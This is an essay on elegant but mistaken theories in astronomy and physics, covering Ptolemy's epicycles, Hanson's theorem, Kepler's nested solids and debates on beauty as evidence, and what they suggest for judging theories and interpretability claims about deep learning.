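# Elegant but wrong theories in the history of science, and what they teach about theories of deep learning

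## What it means for a theory to be elegant, to fit, and to be wrong

Scientists often value a theory for its elegance, meaning its simplicity, its symmetry, or the way it explains separate facts with one rule. Some elegant theories in astronomy, physics and chemistry closely matched the observations of their day and were still wrong. The same problem now arises in the study of deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that trains large neural networks on data, because researchers are proposing compact mathematical accounts of systems that nobody designed line by line.

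A formula that closely matches known data may or may not hold for new data. Two examples show this, and neither formula came with an explanation of why it should work. In the eighteenth century, Johann Titius and Johann Bode spread a rule, based on a doubling series, for the planets' distances from the Sun. It put the planet after Uranus at 38.8 times the Earth's distance, but Neptune is at 30.1 times. In 1885, Johann Balmer found a formula using whole numbers for four wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits, and it also matched hydrogen lines he had not used.

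### Elegance, fit and truth

Elegance can mean several things. *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), a paper on cosmology, distinguishes parsimony, the preference for as few kinds of entity as possible (often called Ockham's razor), from mathematical harmony, the Pythagorean and Platonic belief that the world has a beautiful structure. The preference for simplicity also takes two forms. One can prefer the simpler of two theories that explain the same observations, or keep looking for a simpler theory even when the existing one works and has no competitor. *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (2024) finds the second form much harder to justify, though it drives a good deal of speculative physics.

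Even a modest preference for simpler theories requires a way to measure simplicity. In *Beauty & Revolution in Science*, the philosopher of science McAllister (1996) lists several ways to rank formulas: by the number of variables, by the size of the highest exponent, and by whether the exponents are whole numbers. Among x + z, x³ and x^1.5, the first has the most variables, the second has the highest exponent, and the third has an exponent that isn't a whole number. No neutral rule decides which criterion matters most. Kepler's law makes a planet's year proportional to the 1.5 power of its distance from the Sun, though squaring both sides makes the exponents whole numbers.

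Fit is how closely a theory's predictions match measurements, whereas a theory is true if the world is as it describes. A theory can fit well without being true. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner gave the example of the free-electron theory, which treats the electrons in a metal as if they moved unhindered. It accounts remarkably well for many properties of metals and insulators, yet physicists regard it as a crude approximation. A true theory can also fail to match the data, because every experiment tests the theory together with assumptions about the instruments and conditions, any of which may be wrong.

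A short formula is not necessarily an explanation. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed work that uses software to extract equations from data. They found that researchers tend to assume they understand an equation if it has few terms. They argue that understanding requires knowledge of the mechanism, which a longer equation sometimes conveys better.

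### Four ways of being wrong

The simplest way for a theory to be wrong is for data to refute it. Physicists proposed a particle called the axion to explain why the strong nuclear force respects a symmetry that it could break. *Screams for Explanation* (Hossenfelder, 2018) recounts how experimenters looked for the particle and ruled it out. This kind of failure is respectable, because data can refute a theory only if it forbids some possible observations.

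Theorists then amended their models so that the axion became harder to detect. Such an amendment may be correct, but each one reduces what the theory rules out, and a theory can become so flexible that it excludes nothing. For example, a theory that every throw of a die gives a number from one to six will never be contradicted, but nobody learns anything from its success.

A third kind of error is to take a coincidence for a law. The Sun and the Moon look almost the same size from the Earth because the Sun is about 400 times as wide as the Moon and about 400 times as far away. The match is close and easy to state, but no law produces it. The measurements are correct, but it would be a mistake to expect the same match between the Sun and the moons of other planets.

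Finally, a theory can give the wrong explanation for a real pattern. In Niels Bohr's early model of the atom, electrons circled the nucleus in fixed orbits. The model gave the right energies for hydrogen, but the orbits do not exist, and quantum mechanics later explained the energies differently. Wigner counted Bohr's model among the "false" theories with alarmingly accurate results. This error is probably the hardest of the four to catch, because more data of the same kind will keep confirming the pattern.

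### Parameters, chance and rival explanations

A few statistical terms make these errors easier to tell apart. A free parameter is a number or choice that the theorist sets from the data. Suppose someone measures 2, 3 and 5 at x = 1, 2 and 3. The curve y = 2 − 0.5x + 0.5x² passes through all three points exactly. The fit is unimpressive because the formula has three free parameters, which can be set to match any three values. If the last measurement were 50 instead of 5, different settings would fit just as well.

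The choice of formula and the choice of which awkward cases to leave out also count as free parameters. If a theorist tries twenty unrelated formulas, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing some test by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Readers who see only the formula that passed will take its success as much stronger evidence than it is.

At x = 4 the curve gives 8. This is a novel prediction, a consequence we can check against facts that weren't used to build the theory. An old measurement works as well as a new one, provided it wasn't used to choose the formula.

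But 2, 3 and 5 are also the first three prime numbers, which would make the next value 7, and the first three values of 2^(x−1) + 1, which would make it 9. All three rules have zero error so far. Statisticians call a problem identifiable when the available observations fit only one of the explanations considered, so this problem is not identifiable until someone takes a fourth measurement. Sometimes no further measurement of the same kind can help. If an observer can see only the product of two numbers, and it is 12, then repeating the observation will never distinguish 3 × 4 from 2 × 6.

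A null model is a system with the same general constraints but without the claimed structure. It shows how good a fit arises without that structure. If a man who claims to foresee coin tosses gets seven out of ten right, the null model is a man who guesses. A guesser gets seven or more right about 17 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence of foresight.

A common formula is the power law, y = a·x^b. With a = 100 and b = −0.5, the values x = 1, 100 and 10,000 give y = 100, 10 and 1, so every hundredfold increase in x divides y by ten. When both axes are logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line with slope b, but many other curves also look straight on such axes over a short range.

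### The debate on beauty as evidence

Beauty could still count as evidence if beautiful theories had proved true more often than ugly ones. Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, believed something close to this. *The Evolution of the Physicist's Picture of Nature* (Dirac, 1963) describes how Erwin Schrödinger reached a wave equation for the electron by seeking a beautiful generalisation of earlier ideas. Schrödinger applied it to hydrogen, got the wrong numbers and dropped the work for some months. Later he noticed that a rougher version without relativistic corrections agreed with observation, and he published that. The original equation had failed because it didn't account for the electron's spin, which nobody yet knew about. Dirac concluded that a theorist should care more about beautiful equations than about agreement with experiment.

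The slogan has a better argument behind it than its wording suggests. When a theory and its background assumptions fail together, the data alone cannot settle which to keep, so something else has to guide the choice. Still, fixing the theory of the electron took a new equation, which Dirac published in 1928, so Schrödinger's hesitation looks less foolish than Dirac made it sound. The same taste also misled Dirac. He disliked renormalisation, a procedure physicists still use to remove infinities from the quantum theory of electrons and light, and he suspected that its very close agreement with experiment was a fluke like that of Bohr's orbits.

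Wigner's case rests on successes that flexible fitting cannot account for. He argued that mathematicians develop concepts for their formal beauty and because they allow ingenious manipulation, with no thought of physics. Yet physical laws stated in those concepts hold more accurately, and in more cases, than the original evidence could show. Newton could verify his law of gravitation to about 4 per cent, and it later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a per cent. Werner Heisenberg's original rules for calculating atomic quantities made no sense for helium, which has two electrons, but the matrix mechanics developed from them gave helium's lowest energy level correctly to one part in ten million.

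Wigner did not conclude, however, that a beautiful theory must be true. He compared physicists to a man with a bunch of keys who opens every door on the first or second try and begins to doubt that each key belongs to only one door. Einstein had remarked that physicists accept only beautiful theories. Wigner answered that this explains, at best, which theories physicists are willing to believe, not why those theories are accurate.

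McAllister's account of the physicists' confidence, which he calls the aesthetic induction, needs no link between beauty and truth. A scientific community gives each property of theories, such as a symmetry or a mechanical model, an aesthetic weight in proportion to the success of the recent theories that had it, so the sense of beauty follows success. The history supports him fairly well. *In Physics, Beauty Doesn't Equal Truth* (2018), Hossenfelder's essay on the site Erraticus, points out that Kepler's contemporaries found ellipses ugly, and that James Clerk Maxwell was uneasy about his own electromagnetic theory because scientists of his day preferred mechanical models. Few physicists now find ellipses or Maxwell's theory ugly.

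McAllister still thinks the habit is reasonable. If some aesthetic property does go with success, learning from the record is as likely to find it as any other method, and if none does, no method will. He sees "little evidence" that anyone has found such a property yet. The philosopher Lyu Fu, in *Beauty Leads to Truth*, objects that the habit can do harm, since a mistaken taste can misdirect research. Fu proposes consistency as a reliable aesthetic property, because theories that contradict themselves have historically done worse than their consistent successors. That seems right, but consistency can only rule out theories that contradict themselves and can't help us choose between two consistent rivals.

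Hossenfelder's strongest argument is against naturalness, the demand that a theory's pure numbers (those without units) lie close to 1. Physicists tend to treat a very large or very small number as improbable, and so as needing an explanation. But whether a number is improbable depends on the distribution one assumes. Values near 1 are typical if the assumed spread is about 1, and values near 10⁻¹⁴ are typical if it is about 10⁻¹⁴, so the conclusion only repeats the assumption. Early critics of the idea that the Earth moves made this mistake when they objected that the stars would have to be unnaturally far away. They had assumed a distribution of stellar distances that nobody had measured.

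Hossenfelder knows of only one successful prediction from naturalness, the charm quark, and at least three failures, including the mass of the Higgs boson. Mistakes of taste have also become harder to correct. In the past, data forced theorists to give up bad ideals, but Hossenfelder (2018), in *A Theory with No Strings Attached*, notes that experiments now take decades and cost billions of dollars, and that theorists' preferences help decide which ones are run.

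In *Has elegance betrayed physics?*, a review of Hossenfelder's book, the physicist Frank Wilczek (2018) replied that symmetry is at the core of the standard model of particle physics and helped physicists discover it. He thought her real target was the self-satisfaction that lets theorists disengage from experiment. Their views are closer than they sound, because Wilczek's examples concern where good hypotheses come from, while Hossenfelder's complaint is strongest when theorists rely on beauty in place of a test that has not happened. Symmetry can be an excellent guide to what is worth testing, yet add very little to the case for a theory once the results are in.

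If McAllister is right that past successes form scientists' taste in theories, carrying that taste into a new field raises a further difficulty, because those successes happened elsewhere. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares regularities in neural networks with the laws of Kepler, Snell, Boyle and Ohm. The comparison may turn out to be apt, but simple laws do not yet have the record of success with neural networks that they have in physics.

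### Neural networks, and why access is not explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its basic part, a unit, multiplies each incoming number by a weight and adds up the results. With inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1, the sum is 5. The unit then usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as replacing any negative sum with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Many units form a layer, and their activations form a list of numbers, or vector, that feeds into the next layer. The vectors that encode the network's inputs at a given layer are the network's representation of those inputs at that layer.

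Training sets the weights by reducing the loss, a number that measures how bad the outputs are. If the unit above should have produced 4 but produced 5, its loss, measured as squared error, is 1. The training program uses calculus to find which way to move each weight to reduce the loss, then takes a small step that way. In this example, one step could change the weights to 2.8 and −1.1, the output to 4.5 and the loss to 0.25. Training a large network repeats this for billions of weights over enormous amounts of data. A network generalises if its loss is also low on examples that were not used in training.

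Engineers call a network's weights its "parameters", which can be confusing because a theory about the network has free parameters of its own, often only two or three. When judging the theory's fit, one must count those rather than the weights.

Deep learning researchers can observe what they study more completely than most scientists can. Simon and colleagues list four components of any deep learning system: the architecture (how the units connect), the data, the task that defines the loss, and the learning rule. Researchers know all four exactly and can record every weight and activation at every step. Simon and colleagues argue that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Someone with the full list of weights can reproduce every output and still not know why the network handles one sentence well and the next one badly.

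An explanation of a network has to be simpler than the network, and several simplifications may work equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) searched small trained networks for circuits, parts that carry out an identifiable step of computation. Even with complete access to the networks, it found many different circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and more than one valid interpretation of what a given circuit computes.

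A method can also seem to find meaningful structure where there is none, and null models can expose this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" to social emotion because they had deliberately not corrected for making thousands of comparisons at once. The paper repeats the exercise on a version of BERT, a language model, with random weights. A simple classifier could tell favourable from unfavourable film reviews with some success using the network's activations on 300 sentences, although the network had learned nothing about films or opinions. Different words produce different activations even when the weights are random, and enough of that difference remains for a classifier to use.

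## Epicycles: a method that can fit almost any path

For about 1,400 years, astronomers calculated the positions of the planets by adding circles together. Greek astronomers began the method in the last centuries BC, and Claudius Ptolemy of Alexandria gave it its lasting form around AD 150 in his treatise the *Almagest*. Today "epicycles" is an insult for any theory rescued by adding parts. The insult is based partly on mistaken history, and it overlooks that Ptolemy's astronomy contained correct information about the solar system even though it put a motionless Earth in the middle.

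### How two circles turn a planet back

A planet usually drifts eastward against the stars from night to night. Occasionally it slows, stops, moves westward for some weeks, and then turns east again. Astronomers call the westward movement retrograde motion. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn go through it only around when they are opposite the Sun in the sky.

In Ptolemy's model, a planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves around a larger circle, the deferent. Both motions are in the same direction. On the far side of the epicycle the two motions add up, and the planet moves quickly eastward. On the near side the epicycle carries the planet backwards, and if it does so faster than the deferent carries it forwards, an observer on Earth sees the planet reverse.

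With the Earth at the centre of the deferent, the whole arrangement fits in one line:

z(t) = R·e^(iωt) + r·e^(iΩt)

Here z is the planet's position on a flat plane and t is the time. The expression e^(iωt) stands for an arrow of length 1 that turns at the steady rate ω. Multiplying it by R gives the arrow from the Earth to the centre of the epicycle. The second term is an arrow of length r that turns at the rate Ω and runs from that centre to the planet. Adding the two terms places the arrows end to end, which gives the planet's position relative to the Earth.

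Ptolemy's figures for Mars are R = 60 and r = 39.5, in arbitrary units. The first arrow turns once in 687 days, or 0.524 degrees a day, and the second turns once a year, or 0.986 degrees a day. When Mars is nearest, the arrows point in opposite directions and the planet is 60 − 39.5 = 20.5 units away. Its apparent speed is then (60 × 0.524 − 39.5 × 0.986) / 20.5, or about −0.37 degrees a day, with the minus sign meaning westward. When Mars is farthest, the arrows point in the same direction and the planet is 99.5 units away, so its apparent speed is (60 × 0.524 + 39.5 × 0.986) / 99.5, or about 0.71 degrees a day eastward.

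Two circles are not quite enough, because the real planets move unevenly and their backward loops vary in size. Ptolemy therefore moved the centre of the deferent away from the Earth, making the deferent an eccentric circle. He also added a point called the equant, which is as far from the centre as the Earth is, but on the opposite side. The epicycle's centre turns at a constant rate as seen from the equant, so it moves faster on the side nearer the Earth. *The Ptolemaic universe*, a chapter of the history *From Eudoxus to Einstein*, reports that an equant gives longitudes within 10 arcminutes of modern theory, about a third of the width of the full Moon. Many later astronomers still disliked the equant because it broke the rule that heavenly bodies move in circles at constant speed.

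### Hanson's theorem and what follows from it

In *The Mathematical Power of Epicyclical Astronomy* (1960), the philosopher of science Norwood Russell Hanson set out to correct historians who thought Ptolemy's mathematics was feeble. He considered a point that moves along a continuous closed path of finite length and repeats its motion at regular intervals. He showed that for any error greater than zero, however small, some finite number of circles, each turning at a constant rate, will stay within that error of the point at every moment.

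The proof uses the Fourier series, a nineteenth-century method for writing a repeating motion as a sum of simple ones. If the time scale makes one repetition last 2π, the series is

z(t) = c₀ + c₁e^(it) + c₋₁e^(−it) + c₂e^(2it) + c₋₂e^(−2it) + …

Every term after the first is a circle. The size of its coefficient c is the circle's radius, and the coefficient's angle is the starting position. The number in the exponent is the number of turns per repetition, and a minus sign means the turns go in the opposite direction. The constant c₀ shifts the whole figure, as an eccentric does. For paths of the kind Hanson described, the sum approaches the true position everywhere at once, so a finite number of terms can closely approximate the whole path.

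Hanson used epicycles to draw a square orbit and a triangular one. Several historians and philosophers refused to believe the drawings until he assured them there was no trick. For a point that moves around a square at constant speed, the second circle has a ninth of the radius of the first and turns backwards three times as fast. The third has a twenty-fifth of the radius of the first and turns forwards five times as fast. With four circles, the error is at most about 5 per cent of the distance from the centre to a corner, and with ten it is at most about 2 per cent. Hanson extended the result to some motions that never exactly repeat by allowing circles whose periods have no common multiple.

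No closed path could therefore refute the claim that planets move on some combination of circles, so fitting such a path is no evidence for the claim. Each extra circle adds up to three free parameters: a radius, a rate of rotation and a starting angle. The theorem also assumes the whole path is known. Someone who has watched half an orbit can fit many different sets of circles to it, and those sets will give different paths for the other half.

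An epicycle model with fixed circles, however, allows only one path. Inference's *Ptolemy versus Copernicus* collects the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe's comparisons between the published tables and his own observations, the best before the telescope. On 10 August 1593, the Ptolemaic tables put Mars more than five degrees too far east, about ten times the width of the Moon. The tables based on Nicolaus Copernicus's Sun-centred theory of 1543 put it more than four degrees too far west. Anyone with a good instrument could detect these errors.

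Ptolemy's model of the Moon matched its path across the sky but got its apparent size wrong. To get the Moon's direction right, he had to let its distance from the Earth vary by a factor of about 1.9. The Moon should then look nearly twice as wide at some times as at others, but its apparent width changes by only 14 per cent.

*Epicycles, eccentrics, and ellipses* (1985) calculates that fairly simple extensions of the circular models, some with one or two extra epicycles, would have been accurate enough for Tycho's observations. Circular models could therefore still have fit the data, and corrected the planetary tables, when Johannes Kepler gave them up for the ellipse.

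### Right numbers under a wrong description

Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, which gives the two arrows a new meaning. The position of Mars as seen from the Earth is its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's position relative to the Sun. If both orbits are circles, this is again a sum of two turning arrows, and the minus sign only reverses the second arrow's starting direction. The first arrow is as long as the radius of Mars's orbit and turns once in 687 days. The second is as long as the radius of the Earth's orbit and turns once a year, so Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is the Earth's own orbit, seen from the Earth.

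Ptolemy could measure the planets' directions but not their distances. *Ptolemy's cosmos, to scale* points out that doubling the size of both Saturn's deferent and its epicycle leaves its path across the sky unchanged, so the observations fix only the ratio of the epicycle's radius to the deferent's. If Copernicus was right, that ratio should equal the Earth's distance from the Sun divided by the planet's. The epicycle radii below are Ptolemy's, taken from Goddu's *Ptolemy, Copernicus, and Kepler on linear distances*.

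| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle radius (deferent = 60) | Epicycle ÷ deferent | Earth's distance ÷ planet's distance (modern) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 39.5 | 0.658 | 0.656 | +0.3% |
| Jupiter | 11.5 | 0.192 | 0.192 | −0.3% |
| Saturn | 6.5 | 0.108 | 0.105 | +3.3% |

*The Ptolemaic universe* lists a slightly larger epicycle for Saturn, 6.53, which would raise the last difference to about 4 per cent. Either way, the agreement is remarkable, because Ptolemy fitted the numbers separately for each planet and wrongly put the Earth at the centre.

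Ptolemy had no way to read his fitted ratios as distances. To get distances, he separately assumed that the spheres carrying the planets fit together without gaps, which put Saturn on average 3.4 times as far from the Earth as Mars. If the epicycles of Mars and Saturn are the same circle seen from two distances, Ptolemy's ratios make Saturn's orbit 39.5 / 6.5, or 6.1, times as wide as Mars's. The modern figure is 6.3, so the ratios were good and the error in his distances came from the theory.

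The model contained hints that the epicycles had a common cause. For all three planets, the second arrow turns exactly once a year and stays parallel to the line from the Earth to the average position of the Sun. Ptolemy had to build this in separately for each planet. In Copernicus's system, it follows from the Earth's own orbit around the Sun, and a planet appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it.

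Many historians and philosophers think this did not give early Copernicans good evidence, since either system could be made to yield everything anyone had observed by 1600. Crupi (2023) disagrees in *The case of early Copernicanism*, arguing that an observation strongly supports a theory if the theory lets us derive it from other, independent observations, even when all of them are old. The sizes of the epicycles seem to meet that standard. Copernicus's system places the slower planets farther out, so slower planets should have smaller epicycles, and the table shows that they do. In Ptolemy's system, Saturn could just as well have had the largest epicycle of the three.

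The equant also closely approximates the way a planet speeds up and slows down on Kepler's ellipse, as the historian Owen Gingerich shows in *The Astronomy and Cosmology of Copernicus* (1974). The Sun sits at one focus of the ellipse, and the equant corresponds to the empty focus. Some philosophers hold that a false theory succeeds only because of parts that are roughly true and that its successors keep. *Does Explaining Past Success Require (Enough) Retention?* (Díez, Recio and Carman, 2022) tests this view on Ptolemy's and Kepler's predictions for Mars. The epicycle ratios match the view well, though nobody could have told from Ptolemy's fit alone which parts of his theory would last.

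### The legend of the added circles

Gingerich recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, the standard planetary tables of the late Middle Ages, and found that they used Ptolemy's plain theory with only two or three small changes to the parameters. He then used them to calculate daily positions for 300 years and compared these with the best almanacs of the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. The almanac makers had used the same plain theory. These findings contradict the popular story that medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles to epicycles as they found errors, until the system became unworkable and Copernicus replaced it.

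Gingerich traces the story to a remark by Copernicus, who ended an early sketch of his system by announcing that 34 circles were enough to describe the whole universe. Nineteenth-century writers then imagined an earlier system that needed far more. Copernicus did know that the tables were inaccurate. In his copy, he noted that Mars was more than two degrees ahead of its predicted position and Saturn one and a half degrees behind, which matches the tables' errors for early 1504. He never gave these errors as a reason for a new astronomy, probably because he knew that new parameters would correct them.

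Astronomers did sometimes put one epicycle on another, to keep to the principle that celestial motion is circular and constant. Ibn ash-Shatir did so in fourteenth-century Damascus to get rid of the equant, which violated that principle. Copernicus had the same aim and used the same device in his early sketch, but later settled on an eccentric circle with one small epicycle for most of the planets. According to a University of Texas text, his model has about as many epicycles as Ptolemy's and is not appreciably more accurate.

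Copernicus had two ideals of beauty, a Sun-centred order and constant motion in circles, and only the first has survived. His early readers tended to prefer the second. Erasmus Reinhold, who calculated astronomical tables based on Copernicus's book, wrote on the title page of his copy that celestial motion is circular and uniform, or made up of such motions. But he left few notes on the opening pages, where Copernicus puts the Sun at the centre.

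### What the phases of Venus ruled out

In 1610 Galileo saw through a telescope that Venus has phases like the Moon's. Ptolemy had placed the whole epicycle of Venus between the Earth and the Sun, so the planet's sunlit side would always face mostly away from us and we would never see more than a crescent. Galileo first saw a small, nearly full disc, which grew into a large crescent over the following months. Venus can look nearly full only if it passes around the far side of the Sun.

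This refuted Ptolemy's arrangement but not his account of where Venus appears in the sky. Enlarging the deferent until the centre of the epicycle sits on the Sun, and enlarging the epicycle in proportion, gives Venus the right phases and keeps its path among the stars the same. No record of Venus's positions in the sky, however long, could have settled the matter. That required an observation that depends on where Venus is in relation to the Sun.

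The phases of Venus did not rule out another Earth-centred system. Tycho had proposed that the Sun goes round the Earth while the other planets go round the Sun. Subtracting the Earth's motion from everything in Copernicus's system gives Tycho's. All the distances and angles among the Sun, the Earth and the planets stay the same at every moment, so the phases, the backward loops and the ratios in the table do too. Evidence about the planets' relative positions therefore cannot show which of the two systems is right.

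If the Earth orbits the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year, but they are so far away that astronomers first measured such a shift only in the 1830s. Well before then, Isaac Newton's mechanics had given most astronomers a reason to believe that the Earth, being much lighter than the Sun, orbits it.

### Calling a model "epicycles"

Comparing a description to epicycles is fair when someone offers its close fit as evidence for it, though it could have fitted almost anything. The comparison is easy to apply to neural networks because they are so flexible. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a network 1,000 times, from different random starting weights, on noisy points from a simple wavy curve between x = 20 and x = 40. Each run fitted those points well, but the typical error over the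 whole range from 0 to 50 varied from about 29 to 185 between runs.

A flexible method doesn't make every model built with it arbitrary. Ptolemy had roughly five numbers to set for the longitude of an outer planet: the epicycle's size, the amount and direction of the deferent's offset, and the planet's period and starting position. Hanson's theorem, by contrast, allows an unlimited number of circles. The fitted numbers can also still be useful when the picture behind them is wrong.

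In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that adding a benchmark, or standard test, for each new ability of language models is like adding an epicycle for each new observation, and never leads to a simple law. This repeats the legend that astronomers kept adding epicycles in this way. The analogy is also loose because an epicycle is an adjustable part of a theory, whereas a new benchmark is a new measurement, which gives a theory another chance to fail.

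Krakauer's own results suggest a better parallel. Among 19 models scored on the same five benchmarks, a single underlying score accounts for 90 per cent of the variation, and for 77 per cent after he removes the general improvement over time. The separate measurements share a common ingredient, much as Ptolemy's separate planetary models share a yearly circle. This ingredient might come from a mechanism the 19 models share or from the overlap in their training data, and Krakauer's attempt to distinguish the two gave a mixed result.

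## Kepler's nested solids and his ellipse

Astronomers could adjust epicycles to fit almost any path. Johannes Kepler's first theory of the planets left much less to adjust, because its numbers came from geometry. In 1596, as a young mathematics teacher in Graz, he published the *Mysterium Cosmographicum*, in which he tried to explain why there should be six planets and why they are spaced as they are. His theory was wrong, but over the next 22 years he found three laws of planetary motion that astronomers still use, and he regarded them as part of the same project.

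### Five solids between six spheres

A regular solid has identical regular polygons for faces, with the same number meeting at every corner. At least three faces must meet there, and their angles must add up to less than 360 degrees, because at 360 degrees they would lie flat. Equilateral triangles have angles of 60 degrees, so three, four or five can meet at a corner, which gives the tetrahedron, the octahedron and the icosahedron. Three squares make 270 degrees and give the cube, and three pentagons make 324 degrees and give the dodecahedron. Three hexagons make 360 degrees, so there are only five regular solids.

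Euclid had proved in the *Elements* that there are only five regular solids, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* stresses how much Kepler's argument relied on that proof. In his scheme, five solids fit between six planetary spheres, so without a sixth solid there could be no seventh planet. The argument also required Copernicus to be right, because he had six planets, including the Earth, while Ptolemy had seven wandering bodies, including the Sun and the Moon.

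Every regular solid has an outer sphere through its corners and an inner sphere that touches the middle of each face. For a cube with sides of length 2, the inner radius is 1 and the outer radius is √3, so the ratio of inner to outer is 0.577. The octahedron has the same ratio. The dodecahedron and the icosahedron share a ratio of 0.795, and the tetrahedron's is 0.333.

Kepler put a cube inside Saturn's sphere and Jupiter's sphere inside the cube. Moving inwards, he put a tetrahedron between Jupiter and Mars, a dodecahedron between Mars and the Earth, an icosahedron between the Earth and Venus, and an octahedron between Venus and Mercury. A planet's distance from the Sun varies, so each sphere is a shell thick enough to hold the whole orbit. Each solid's corners touch the inner surface of the outer planet's shell, which marks that planet's nearest distance from the Sun. Its faces touch the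 outer surface of the inner planet's shell, which marks that planet's farthest distance.

Gingerich's *Johannes Kepler* (2008), a biographical entry, quotes Kepler's account of the discovery. On 19 July 1595, while drawing triangles inside a circle for his class, he noticed that they outlined a smaller circle. The two circles had nearly the same proportion as the orbits of Saturn and Jupiter. He tried and failed to fit other flat figures into the remaining gaps between orbits, then asked himself why he was using flat figures for orbits in three dimensions.

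### How well the solids fit

The table compares Kepler's ratios with modern orbits. Distances are in units of the Earth's average distance from the Sun, and the last column gives the ratios Kepler took from Copernicus.

| Solid | Outer planet, nearest | Inner planet, farthest | Modern ratio | Solid's ratio | Error | Copernicus's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Saturn, 9.023 | Jupiter, 5.455 | 0.605 | 0.577 | −4.5% | 0.635 |
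| Tetrahedron | Jupiter, 4.951 | Mars, 1.666 | 0.336 | 0.333 | −0.9% | 0.333 |
| Dodecahedron | Mars, 1.381 | Earth, 1.017 | 0.736 | 0.795 | +8.0% | 0.757 |
| Icosahedron | Earth, 0.983 | Venus, 0.728 | 0.741 | 0.795 | +7.3% | 0.794 |
| Octahedron | Venus, 0.718 | Mercury, 0.467 | 0.650 | 0.577 | −11.1% | 0.723 |
| Octahedron, Kepler's exception | Venus, 0.718 | Mercury, 0.467 | 0.650 | 0.707 | +8.9% | 0.723 |

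The octahedron's prediction for Mercury differed from Copernicus's figures by 20 per cent. Kepler therefore let Mercury's sphere extend through the octahedron's faces. He used the largest sphere that fits within the square formed by four of the octahedron's edges, whose radius is 0.707 times that of the sphere enclosing the octahedron. With this change, four of the five gaps came within about 5 per cent. The fifth, set by the cube, was off by 9 per cent, and Kepler remarked that nobody would be surprised by this at Jupiter's great distance.

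Better measurements made some of these fits worse. The icosahedron had matched Copernicus's figure almost exactly and now misses by 7 per cent. The exception for Mercury, which once cut the error from 20 per cent to 2, now cuts it only from 11 to 9. The tetrahedron still fits very well, and the cube fits better than it did in 1596.

### How much Kepler could choose

Five solids can go in 120 orders. In two pairs, both solids have the same ratio, so these orders give only 30 different sets of predictions, and Kepler's is the closest of the 30 to the real distances. Finding it takes little insight, since the tetrahedron goes in the widest gap, the dodecahedron and the icosahedron in the two narrowest, and the other two in the remaining gaps.

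Kepler gave reasons for the order of his solids, and repeated them in 1619 in a book translated as *Harmonies of the World* (Kepler, 1939). He called the cube, tetrahedron and dodecahedron primary; each has three faces meeting at every corner. He placed these outside the Earth's orbit and the two secondary solids inside it. The cube is outermost as the "firstborn", the tetrahedron is next because it can be cut from a cube, and the octahedron is innermost as the first of the secondary solids. Keeping the primary solids outside the Earth's orbit reduces the number of possible orders from 120 to 12. But Kepler already knew the planets' distances when he chose the order, and he could just as well have placed a firstborn solid next to the Sun.

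Kepler also chose to use thick shells. Cook's *Planets and Platonic solids* uses the planets' average distances instead, which puts the dodecahedron off by 22 per cent and the tetrahedron by 13 per cent. The shells reduce these errors to 8 per cent and 1 per cent, but they make the fit for Mercury worse. With average distances, the octahedron would have been off by only 6 per cent and needed no exception.

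A rough null model shows how much these freedoms raise the odds of a good fit. If the five ratios were random numbers spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.9, a single fixed order of the solids would come within 10 per cent of all five about once in 3,300 tries. A free choice of order raises the chance to about one in 110, and also allowing the second ratio for the octahedron raises it to about one in 36. Kepler's fit was therefore lucky, but much less so than it looks. These odds depend on the range assumed, and they leave out the shells and the ideas he had already tried and dropped that summer.

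Planets around other stars offer a more realistic comparison. In *Kepler's Platonic Model and Its Application to Exoplanetary Systems*, Wang (2025) tried every nesting of the solids on known systems with three to six planets. The closest match was the three-planet system Kepler-271, whose two ratios between neighbouring orbits are within 0.2 per cent of the solids' ratios. The acknowledgements credit ChatGPT and DeepSeek with most of the work. Wang suggests from such matches that geometry may govern some systems, but did not calculate how close the best match would be by chance, and with so many systems and nestings, some would fit closely anyway.

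Wang's score adds up the squared differences between real and predicted ratios, so lower is better. Scores get worse as the number of planets rises, as they also would by chance. The best six-planet system scores 0.24 and the next 0.95. By the same formula, the planets from Mercury to Saturn score about 0.29, which would put them second, so Kepler's own system happens to fit the solids unusually well. Wang gives the Solar System a far worse score, but that score doesn't follow from the formula.

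### Eight arcminutes

Tycho Brahe called the nested solids a clever and polished speculation. In 1600 Kepler went to work for him near Prague, and Tycho assigned him the orbit of Mars to work out. Kepler began with a circle and an equant, but he didn't require the Sun and the equant to be equally far from the circle's centre. After at least seventy trials, he had a model that gave the direction of Mars from the Sun to within two arcminutes.

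The same model gave the wrong distances, which Kepler could tell from how far Mars appeared north or south of the Earth's orbital plane. To correct them, he had to put the orbit's centre halfway between the Sun and the equant, which made the directions wrong by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Earlier astronomers had accepted one model for a planet's east–west position in the sky and another for its north–south position. Kepler wanted one orbit that a physical force could produce, and he trusted Tycho's observations too much to ignore the error. He later wrote that these eight arcminutes "have led to a total reformation of astronomy".

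By then he had a rule for the planet's changing speed. He supposed that a force from the Sun pushed the planets along and weakened with distance, so a planet should move more slowly when farther away. Adding up the distances along an orbit was laborious, so he instead used the area swept out by the line from the Sun to the planet. He knew the substitution was not strictly valid, but it worked well for the Earth. When he applied it to Mars, assuming a circular orbit, he again found an error of eight arcminutes.

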